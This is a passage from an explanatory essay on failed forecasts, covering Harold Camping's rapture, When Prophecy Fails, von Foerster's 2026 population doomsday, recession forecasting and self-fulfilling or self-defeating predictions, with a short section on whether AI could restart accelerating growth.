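The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May 2011. On 14 May they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. The Adventists were a useful comparison group because they had similar beliefs about the end of the world but did not think 21 May was special.

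Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. They circled every amount that they would rather receive in four weeks than get $5 that day. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the participant's choices would count. The chance that they would count was 50% for some participants and 6% for others. If the choices counted, the researchers drew a ball, and the participant got a cheque for the amount on it, payable in four weeks, if they had circled that amount, or a $5 cheque they could cash at once if they had not. As with the Brier score, participants did best by answering truthfully.

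The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Bible study. They excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment, and two people who were only observing Family Radio. That left 23 Family Radio members to compare with 29 Adventists.

The median Adventist was willing to wait four weeks for $7. All but one of the Family Radio members refused to wait for any amount below $500, and the exception held out for $200. These answers give a minimum for how strongly the believers believed. If people normally treat $7 in four weeks as worth $5 now, they value a later dollar at 5/7 of a present one. Let *p* be the chance, in a believer's opinion, that life will go on as usual. Someone who needs $500 to make waiting worthwhile has a *p* given by:

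5 = 5/7 × *p* × 500

This makes *p* 1.4%, so the typical believer was at least 98.6% sure of the rapture. That forecast has a Brier score of about 0.97, where 1 is the worst possible.

The experiment is good evidence that these people were sincere. They chose in private, so they were unlikely to be showing off to one another. The Adventists trusted the researchers to pay later, which makes it less likely that the believers refused because they doubted they would be paid. But the sample was small, and about half of those approached declined to take part after reading the consent form. The stakes were also fairly low. If the choice counted, someone who accepted every amount above $5 could expect about $79, which was $74 more than someone who refused them all. The expected cost of refusing was therefore $37 when the choice had a 50% chance of counting, and less than $5 when it had a 6% chance.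 Some people with doubts might have given up that much to feel loyal to their faith. The believers' answers were about the same at both odds, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the odds. Research ethics rules prevented the team from offering much larger sums.

Willingness to lose money on a forecast is therefore evidence of what the forecaster believes, but it doesn't show that the forecaster has good reasons. Almost all of Camping's followers were willing to lose money on his forecast, and it was wrong.

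### Moving the date

Augenblick and colleagues also studied 1,538 posts on a message board about the prophecy, from the month before 21 May and the month after. Camping had said that the rapture would start at sunset in the first time zone to reach it, which includes New Zealand. Two hours after that time, the board's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the real deadline was midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time, which gave them another hour. The revisions continued until about 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgement had taken place, an explanation much like Edson's in 1844. The world also did not end on 21 October, the date Camping had originally given for its destruction.

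Joshua Mhlakela, a South African preacher, said that the rapture would come on 23 or 24 September 2025. His prediction spread mainly on social media, and many people on TikTok discussed how to prepare. The rapture did not happen on either day.

Moving a date is sometimes reasonable, as in the earlier example of an event with a steady 5% chance each year. But when a forecaster was nearly certain of a particular day, a miss is strong evidence that at least one of the assumptions was wrong, and the forecaster usually can't tell which. Most Millerites kept assuming that prophetic days meant years and that Daniel was writing about the end of the world. They changed the season and became as confident in October as they had been in March. Some critics see a similar habit in AI forecasts.

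### *When Prophecy Fails*

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of what believers do after a dated prediction fails. They studied a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

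No saucers came, and early on 21 December Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the members had mostly avoided publicity until then, but now they called the newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. If the members could persuade others that the prophecy was true, they would find it easier to believe it themselves.

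Festinger's private papers on the study have since become available to researchers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared them with the book and found that the group had sought converts well before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. In the researchers' own notes, Martin is recorded as saying that her job until the flood was to gather new followers.

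Festinger and his colleagues also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots. The book includes this in its account of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin talked to an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The researchers presented this as an example of how hard the group was now trying to win converts.

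The researchers also influenced the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. On the night of the expected rescue, she offered a first explanation for the missing saucers, and Riecken mocked it and walked out. Laughead followed him outside, where Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead replied with a speech about why he had too much at stake to doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about God calling off the flood. So the book's main examples of faith surviving the failure came after Riecken, one of its authors, had prompted them.

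The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceship to pick her up physically. Within two years she was saying that nobody could know when a disaster would come. New followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, in which Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy. He concluded that all the book's major claims were false and that its authors had deliberately misled readers.

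His evidence about the early recruiting and the researchers' interference is strong, but it is less clear that the group "recanted". Laughead told the same UFO magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Like Edson, he replaced a physical event that hadn't happened with a spiritual one that nobody could check. Kelly found no record of Laughead or his wife formally giving up the prophecy, though they stopped promoting it.

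In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas agreed that the study had ethical problems but thought Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruiting. He said that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that a flawed study does little damage to the general idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly had argued in his paper that continued belief in UFOs doesn't count. Festinger and his colleagues set out to explain why people keep believing a particular prophecy after it fails, and Martin's followers had believed in UFOs before they met her.

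A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, noted that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team is a better example of its own theory than Martin's group was. By Kelly's account, the team made a prediction, saw it fail and then worked hard to persuade everyone that it had come true.

### How often movements survive a failed date

In 1985, Melton had already rejected the book's claim about recruiting, because later researchers had looked for the effect and not found it. One of those studies, published in 1962, described about 135 members of a Pentecostal group who went into fallout shelters to wait for a nuclear war. They came out after 42 days and said their faith was stronger, but they made no extra effort to convert anyone. When they reread their leader's prophecies, they decided she had never predicted an imminent attack.

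Melton thought that movements usually survive a failed prediction. He argued that outsiders pay attention only to the date, but members also have a wider set of beliefs, shared rituals and friends in the group. They can reinterpret one prediction without giving up the rest.

Kelly also disputed this in a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), which argued that research on the subject suffers from survivorship bias, because scholars can find and study a surviving group much more easily than one that collapsed within weeks. The same bias makes collections of famous predictions misleading. Even among the groups that scholars have studied, Kelly found that the most common outcome was that the group ended. He also rechecked Melton's evidence and found that, of five groups Melton had cited as survivors, two broke up immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody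 can establish what happened to another.

Some cases fall between the two views. On 29 April 1980, members of a small Baha'i sect went into fallout shelters, expecting a third of the world's population to die within an hour. Robert Balch and his colleagues found that the failure left the sect smaller and less enthusiastic. But it lasted long enough for a follow-up, *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997).

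Kelly also argued that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that rely on a leader's visions or psychic powers. The Millerites and Martin's group fit this pattern. Miller's followers could decide that he had misread Daniel and still trust the Bible. Martin's followers had only her word for what the aliens had said, so when the flood didn't come, they had reason to doubt all her messages.

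The Millerites can support either side, depending on whether one counts believers who kept the prophecy or members of the churches that followed. Most of the people who expected the world to end in 1844 gave up the prophecy, but the movement also produced churches, and the Seventh-day Adventists alone now number hundreds of times Christianity Today's estimate of Miller's following.

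## The population "doomsday" of 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

Unlike William Miller and Harold Camping, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois had data to check their method against. Their curve closely matched population estimates covering about a hundred generations.

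### How growth can reach infinity by a fixed date

In the simplest model, a population grows by the same percentage every year. It always takes the same time to double, so it becomes enormous but never infinite. Biologists usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because animals compete for food. This gives an S-shaped curve that levels off, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles fairly well.

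Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better, invent more and protect itself better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They assumed that the growth rate was proportional to *N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the number of people and *k* is a constant to find from the data. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times *N*:

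d*N*/d*t* = *a* × *N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

This is easiest to solve when *k* is 1, which is close to the value they found. The equation is then d*N*/d*t* = *aN*². Dividing both sides by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *a*, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite. For any *k*, the solution is:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

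Here *t*₀ is the date at which the population becomes infinite, which the authors called "doomsday", and *K* is another constant. When *k* is 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, then 8, then 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 67 years, so the population reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time blow-up.

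### The fitted curve

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best:

- The date *t*₀ was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.
- *K* was 179 billion, give or take 14 billion.
- *k* was 0.990, give or take 0.009.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The decimal .87 puts doomsday in mid-November, but two decimal places are not precise enough to identify the day. Yakovenko (2025) explained in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that von Foerster and his coauthors chose the 13th as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

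They also claimed that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own forecast had to extend the curve only 4% beyond the last data point, so they expected it to be right to within about ten years.

The 4% refers to calendar years, which makes the extrapolation look much safer than it was. The highest population in their data was under 3 billion, and they extended the curve from there to infinity. They knew that the formula failed for the distant past, since it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times astronomers' estimate of the age of the universe at the time.

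### A warning about birth control

Von Foerster and his coauthors predicted in their subtitle that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". This was what Popper called a conditional prediction, and they did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe the date literally and was using the equation to get attention for a real problem.

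At the time, optimists thought technology would always feed a growing population, and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, but wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. They wanted a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population at a chosen level. This meant roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one possible method. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult.

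### What the critics wrote

According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale replied in the journal Science in 1961 that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that the theory could not survive scrutiny. The authors answered that births and deaths alone might explain a population of fruit flies but not one of people, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

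They replied to critics again in 1962, in a letter that Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers call a conditional prediction a projection and an unconditional one a forecast. The doomsday formula was harmless as a projection but poor as a forecast, because nobody had shown that the growth rate could keep rising.

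Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, summarised the other complaints: the date was outlandish, and the equation was suspiciously simple and had no model to justify it.

In October 1961 Keay, a physicist in New Zealand, pointed out in *Future Of The Human Race* that the theory ignored the 15 to 20 years between a person's birth and the birth of their children. Keay thought this would postpone doomsday slightly, but limits on reproduction rule it out. On the curve, the population would have to double in about 13 years from 2000. From January 2026 it would have to double in just over five months, less time than a pregnancy takes. However much food there is, women can have only so many children a year. This limits the growth rate, and a population with a limited growth rate can't become infinite by any date.

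Demographers also had a poor record. According to Wyman, two leading demographers forecast the world's population in 2000 around 1945, and it grew three and a half times as much as they had projected. In 1947 the US Census Bureau projected a range for the country's future population, and within three years the actual population had exceeded it. The Bureau raised its projections, but growth then slowed.

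### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. The table compares the two, using the formula's value for the start of each year.

| Year | Doomsday formula | Real population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 8% above the curve |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 14% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 7% above |
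| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 11% below |
| 2011 | 11.6 billion | 7.0 billion | 40% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 70% below |

"Is Doomsday on Target?", by James Serrin, and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" were therefore reasonable papers when Science published them in 1975 and 1987. Umpleby's title was correct, but growth had already fallen below the rate the curve required. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the curve's 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by only 1.7% a year, while the curve required 2.2%. The population had built up such a lead that it didn't fall below the curve until about 1994.

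This is why writers disagree about when population diverged from the forecast. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) put the start of the divergence in the 1960s, Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues wrote that it was evident from the late 1970s, and *End of the world in 2026?* put it at around 2000. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still reported no clear departure, although it used a version of the curve with a later doomsday. Only the growth rate gave an early warning, peaking at about 2.1% in the late 1960s, less than ten years after the forecast came out.

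The forecast fails even with its stated margin of 5.5 years. With doomsday in 2032, the latest year the margin allows, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020.

### Why the growth rate fell

A population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Death rates fell quickly after the Second World War, which pushed growth above the curve, and then birth rates fell too.

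According to the Pulitzer Center, parents no longer needed to have many children for some to survive, and large families were less useful in crowded cities than on farms. Women also had more independence and didn't accept a life of constant pregnancy. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected better technology and closer contact between people to make the population grow faster. They may have been right for most of history, but in the late twentieth century medicine, cities and education led people to have fewer children.

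By 1997 some demographers thought the change was permanent. In Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), Wolfgang Lutz reported that the world's population would probably never double again. The doomsday curve required it to double by about 2012.

Yakovenko quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal article reporting that the world's fertility rate would soon fall below the level that keeps a population constant, and might already have done so. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to hold fertility at about that level. Some governments restricted family size, most famously China's, but in most countries birth rates fell without anything like a peoplo-stat.

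### Other dates from the same history

Other dates fit the same history about as well, although von Foerster and colleagues treated the close fit as evidence for theirs. In *End of the world in 2026?*, for example, a doomsday of 2100 with *k* set to 1.17 also gives a reasonable match. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used data up to 2000 and got 2052, give or take ten years, which is 25 years later than the original date and more than four times its stated margin. Johansen and Sornette already knew that growth had peaked in about 1970, and took this as a sign that the world was entering a new regime.

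Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues explained why the dates vary so much. The curve is most distinctive close to doomsday, where it shoots upwards, but all the data come from long before that. Small changes in the constants barely affect the fit to past data but move the date by decades. The original margin of 5.5 years allowed for scatter in the data but not for the possibility that the curve was wrong. The margin of 0.7 years on the star merger predicted for 2022 had the same weakness.

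Yakovenko re-examined the population record from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the doomsday curve fits it well only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, and extending that one gives a doomsday in the year 3130. On his figures, Elizabeth I's forecast would have been about 1,100 years out, not 110. Growth became about four times faster around the end of the seventeenth century, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the pattern of growth had already changed once during the two thousand years to which the original curve was fitted.

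For the years from 1700, his best fit puts doomsday in 2030. Since the population can't be infinite, he adjusted the formula so that it reaches a peak at that point:

*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

*C* is a constant, and 32 years is the value that best fits the slowdown since 2000. The formula gives a maximum population of 8.23 billion in 2030, while the UN's main projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s.

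Yakovenko's date already looks doubtful. The UN's figure for 2025 was 8.23 billion, as Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) note in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, and the population was still growing by almost 0.9% a year. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are only slightly lower. His formula's results for later years are harder to believe. The formula is symmetrical, so the population has to fall as fast as it rose, losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years to reach 5.8 billion by 2062. About 60 million people die each year, so at that rate the loss would take 40 years even if nobody had another child. More people will die each year as the world ages, but births would still have to almost stop.

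He borrowed the shape of the peak from quantum physics, and nothing in it represents births, deaths or ages. UN demographers start from the number of people of each age and estimate how many children they will have and how long they will live. They can be wrong about future birth rates, but their method can't produce a prediction that the population will double within five months.

A close fit shows that a formula summarises the past. To predict a date with it, a forecaster also needs to know what causes the pattern and why that cause will continue until the date. For the 2026 prediction to hold, the growth rate had to keep rising to levels no human population had ever reached, so even a perfect fit to the previous two thousand years could not have tested whether it would.

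### Could AI restart the acceleration?

The idea behind the equation, that more people means more inventors, whose technology can support still more people, has outlasted the forecast. Economists including Julian Simon and Michael Kremer saw technology as the main cause of the long acceleration in population. Johansen and Sornette found that a model linking population, capital, research and technology can accelerate dramatically even if none of its parts would alone.

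In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, applied this idea to AI. In a post read on the SSC Podcast (2019), he called the argument "very speculative" and credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with most of the good ideas. Alexander argued that the loop broke in about 1960. Technology kept making people richer, but richer people stopped having more children, so the number of potential inventors no longer rose in step with wealth. If AI could do research, a richer world could buy more researchers instead of waiting for them to be born. Progress could then speed up again, as it had before 1960.

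AI removes the limit that Keay noticed, because a trained model can be copied without waiting for a child to grow up. But the growth rate would keep rising only if the extra research led to enough extra computing power to run still more AI researchers. Chip factories take years to build and some experiments can't be hurried, so these delays could limit growth instead. The historical evidence for the argument is also less clear if fossil fuels caused much of the acceleration after 1700, as Yakovenko thinks, because having more inventors was then only part of the cause.

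Zaccone and colleagues studied a similar loop, in which humanoid robots help to build more humanoid robots. In their model, the robot population can sustain its own growth only if each robot leads to more than one new robot before it wears out. That condition held up fairly well when they varied their assumptions, but the date on which robots would outnumber people changed a great deal. In an extreme scenario, it came as early as 2050, which they said was not a forecast.

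## Forecasting recessions and market crashes

Economists have rarely predicted a recession a year ahead. They publish new growth forecasts every month for dozens of countries, and researchers can check all of them, including those for uneventful years. This record therefore avoids the selection bias in lists of famous failed forecasts.

### 153 recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It used the average forecast for each country from Consensus Forecasts, a regular survey of private-sector economists. It counted a year as a recession if a country's inflation-adjusted output fell from the year before. Of the 1,306 country-years in the data (one country in one year), 153, or 12%, were recessions.

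| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | How far forecasts overstated growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Most of the improvement came after the recession year had started. By October the year is more than three-quarters over, so a forecast for it largely describes what has already happened. Even then, the consensus missed 35 recessions.

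Someone who always predicted "no recession" would have been right in 1,153 of the 1,306 cases. The consensus forecast from April of the year before was right in 1,150. Of its 13 recession calls, 5 came true, compared with a base rate of 12%, so the calls contained some information, but there were too few of them to help much.

These counts somewhat understate how much risk forecasters saw. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will often still forecast positive growth, because growth is the more likely outcome. But if economists had seen extra risk, their forecasts should at least have been lower than usual before a recession. An and colleagues found that in the first months of the year before a recession, forecasts for the recession year were almost the same as for any other year. They started to fall below the usual level only around the middle of the year before the recession.

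Earlier research found the same thing. Loungani (2000), in *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions*, reported that forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead, and had still missed two-thirds of them seven months ahead. In a column for VoxEU, Hites Ahir and Loungani found that the consensus had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. For the 2009 recessions, that was September 2008, when the United States had already been in recession for nine months.

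Forecasters predict recoveries much better than recessions. The San Francisco Fed (2002) reported that, in 26 industrialised countries, forecasts made at the start of a recovery year had an average error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with almost 2 points for those made at the start of a recession year. A forecaster can usually predict a recovery just by saying that growth will return to normal.

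### Why economists miss them

Forecasters may lack the information they need. Economic data arrive late. The economy is also not an isolated system in Popper's sense, and some recessions follow political crises or other shocks from outside it.

Forecasters may also have an incentive not to predict recessions. Loungani quoted the private forecaster Gary Shilling as saying that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". An economist who wrongly predicts a recession may lose clients, while one who misses a recession along with everyone else probably won't. But the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has no clients to lose in this way, did about as badly as the private sector.

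Economists may also revise their forecasts too slowly. An and colleagues tested this by comparing successive revisions of the same forecast. If forecasters used all the available news each time, one revision would not help predict the next. But when the consensus forecast fell by one point between October and April, it tended to fall by another 0.35 points by the following October. The researchers found no clear sign of this pattern in recession years, so slow revision is a weaker explanation for forecasting failures in recessions.

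An and colleagues also checked years of unusually fast growth. Even in December of those years, forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. A fear of giving bad news can't explain why economists missed booms, so they thought lack of information was probably more important than incentives, though they did not claim to have settled the question.

### The American recession that did not come in 2023

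In 2022 many economists made the opposite mistake, predicting a recession that didn't come. American inflation was high, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring it down. Similar rate increases had often led to recessions in the past.

In October 2022, economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession within twelve months at 63% on average, according to *Recession May Loom, Economists Say*, from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM). They expected output to shrink slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023. Bloomberg Economics put the chance at 100% that month, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). The economy grew instead. The Journal's average was still 54% in July 2023 and didn't fall below half until the next survey, when it was 48%, according to NAM's *Economists*.

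The 63% forecast has a Brier score of 0.40, and the 100% forecast scores 1. The 12% base rate from An and colleagues would have scored 0.01. One outcome cannot show that 63% was unreasonable, but nobody had grounds for forecasting 100%. A writer for Econlib agreed that high inflation made a recession somewhat more likely than usual, but argued that economists have no way to predict when growth will turn into recession.

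### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, after the United States announced large new tariffs, the Journal's economists put the chance of a recession within a year at 45%. None followed, so that forecast scores 0.20, a little better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

On 8 November 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave almost no chance of an American recession in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). This was the most confident recent forecast, but also one of the easiest, because less than eight weeks of the year remained.

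Other forecasts from late 2026 are for later years, so nobody can score them yet. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), economists' most common answer for when the next American recession would start was 2029 or later, and they thought a collapse in AI spending was its most likely cause. That date is close to what the base rate alone implies, even if it sounds optimistic. With a 12% chance of recession each year, the chance of avoiding one in both 2027 and 2028 is 77% (0.88 × 0.88).

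Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics had warned of a "deep and painful" recession. Such a warning can be scored for accuracy only if it includes a date and a probability.

### Why a known crash date destroys itself

Suppose a share costs 100 on Monday, and everyone knows that its price will fall to 70 on Friday. Holders will try to sell on Thursday, but buyers also know about the fall and will not pay more than 70, so the price falls on Thursday instead. The same reasoning moves the fall to Wednesday, then to Tuesday, and then to Monday. The price therefore drops to 70 as soon as people learn the date, and it does not fall on Friday.

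If traders are unsure about the forecast, the price moves only part of the way at first. Suppose they see a 50% chance that the share will crash to 70 on Friday and a 50% chance that it will be worth 100. If we ignore interest and any dislike of risk, the share is now worth about 85 to them, so the price falls to 85 at once. On Friday it either drops to 70 or goes back up to 100.

A crash without a known date can remain likely for a long time. A share might, for example, have a 1% chance of falling 30% on any trading day. Investors can still reasonably hold it if it rises by about 0.3% on each day without a crash, because 99 small gains roughly make up for one large loss. The chance of a crash within 250 trading days, about a year, is 92%, so investors can all expect a crash and still have no reason to sell today.

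The argument assumes that traders believe the forecast, can sell freely and agree on what the share will be worth. Someone who discovers the date can be right about Friday, as long as they tell nobody and don't sell enough to move the price.

Share prices do fall on some dates that everyone knows in advance. A company's share price usually drops by about the amount of its dividend on the first day that new buyers will not receive it. Shareholders do not need to sell early to avoid this fall, because they receive the dividend in cash.

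Traders can't sell a country's output before a recession as they can sell shares before a crash, so the argument also doesn't explain why economists miss recessions.

### Roger Babson and Irving Fisher in 1929

On 5 September 1929 the American business forecaster Roger Babson told a conference that "sooner or later a crash is coming, and it may be terrific". The Dow Jones index of leading American shares had peaked two days earlier. On 15 October Irving Fisher, a Yale professor and one of the country's most famous economists, said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". Panic selling began nine days later, and the Dow lost almost a quarter of its value on 28 and 29 October.

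Babson looks like the better forecaster, though he said in the same speech that he was repeating his warnings of the previous two years. The Dow almost doubled between September 1927 and September 1929. Anyone who sold at the 1927 warning missed that rise, and even at the November 1929 low, prices had only fallen back to about their level at the time of that warning. Selling in 1927 became clearly worthwhile only later, as the market kept falling until 1932.

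Babson was right about the direction of the market, but he gave no date, so "sooner or later" could never have been proved wrong. If we take each of his three warnings to mean a crash within a year, he was right once. Fisher's claim was bolder and proved badly wrong within two weeks.

Babson's speech also affected the market he was talking about. Share prices fell by about 3% that day, a drop later called the Babson Break.

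### Forecasts that change what they predict

A self-altering forecast changes the chance of what it predicts because people hear it and react. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound but, like any bank, doesn't keep all its deposits in cash. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot pay them all, and it fails. The rumour was false when it began, but whoever started it can now cite the failure as proof. Merton noted that this happens only in human affairs; predicting the return of Halley's Comet, for example, does not change its orbit.

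Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts that a road will be quiet. Drivers then switch to that road and make it busy.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributed the difference to how people respond to one another. Bank depositors want to do what they expect other depositors to do, because the last ones to withdraw may lose their money. Drivers want to avoid the roads they expect other drivers to take. Forecasts therefore tend to be self-fulfilling for banks and self-defeating for roads.

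Warnings are hard to score because if a government hears one and prevents the disaster, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. But anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that their warning prevented it, so we need evidence that people acted on the warning and that their actions were enough to matter. For example, von Foerster and colleagues wanted their doomsday warning to bring birth rates down, but birth rates fell mostly for other reasons.

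The same excuse doesn't work well for the American recession predicted for 2023. The most obvious way the warnings could have prevented it was by persuading the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, but the Fed kept raising them until July 2023. Companies that believed the warnings had a reason to cut hiring and investment, which would have made a recession more likely.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

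In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like these made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two replies from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices, and Herbert Simon separately showed for elections, that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it.

Suppose unemployment will be 10% next year if the government does nothing. The government reads the official forecast and spends more when it is high. For each point by which the forecast exceeds 4%, this spending lowers unemployment by half a point. If the forecast is *f*, unemployment will be:

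10 − 0.5 × (*f* − 4)

If unemployment would be 10% without a forecast, a forecaster who publishes 10% will be wrong, because the government will respond and bring it down to 7%. A forecast of 7% will also be wrong, because the government will do less and unemployment will be 8.5%. But a forecast of 8% will come true, because the government's response to it will lower unemployment by two points, from 10% to 8%.

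Mathematicians call this a fixed point, a forecast that equals the outcome it produces. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and never jumps as the forecast changes. For example, if the outcome is a percentage, a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 100 cannot be too low. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal at some point in that range.

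The proof fails if people react suddenly. Suppose the government does nothing when forecast unemployment is below 8%, but at 8% or more starts a large programme that cuts unemployment to 6%. Any forecast below 8% then leads to 10% unemployment, and any forecast of 8% or more leads to 6%, so no public forecast is correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think real reactions are so rarely smooth that the theorem hardly ever applies. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a correct forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economic models, unless it uses a very narrow range of data.

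The forecaster also has to know how strongly people will react, and Palacio-Vera pointed out that this includes knowing how much they will believe the forecast. If the government in the first example responds only half as strongly, a forecast of 8% leads to 9% unemployment, and the correct forecast becomes 8.8%.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. If depositors believe whatever they hear about Merton's bank, either "everyone will withdraw" or "everyone will stay" can come true, depending on which the forecaster announces, so the forecaster is choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

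Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters do not need to assume smooth reactions if they learn from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes and choose their forecasts partly at random. But these forecasts may be of little use. In the example with the sudden programme, a forecaster could publish 7.99% half the time and 8% the other half. Unemployment would be 10% half the time and 6% the other half, so the average forecast would almost match the average outcome, but every forecast would be wrong by about two points. Recessions and crashes are also too rare for a forecaster to have many rounds to learn from.

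If a forecaster publicly predicts that a share will crash on Friday, or on any later day, people who believe the forecast sell immediately and the price falls before that day. The forecaster can still be right in public by saying that the share is worth 70 now. That forecast is a fixed point too, because it stays true when people believe it, but it doesn't give the date of a future crash.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting society is making a correct private forecast, before anyone reacts to it. Economists have rarely predicted recessions a year ahead.

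## The fall of the Soviet Union and the record of political forecasters

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, two years after Communist governments fell across eastern Europe. Even in the late 1980s, few specialists had thought this possible. A few writers had predicted it much earlier, and one put a year in his title.

Nobody regularly surveyed experts on how long the Soviet Union would last, the way Consensus Forecasts surveys economists about growth. What we know about who foresaw the collapse comes mostly from people who searched for past predictions after it happened. From the mid-1980s, however, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded experts' political forecasts before the outcomes were known and scored them all.

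### What the specialists expected

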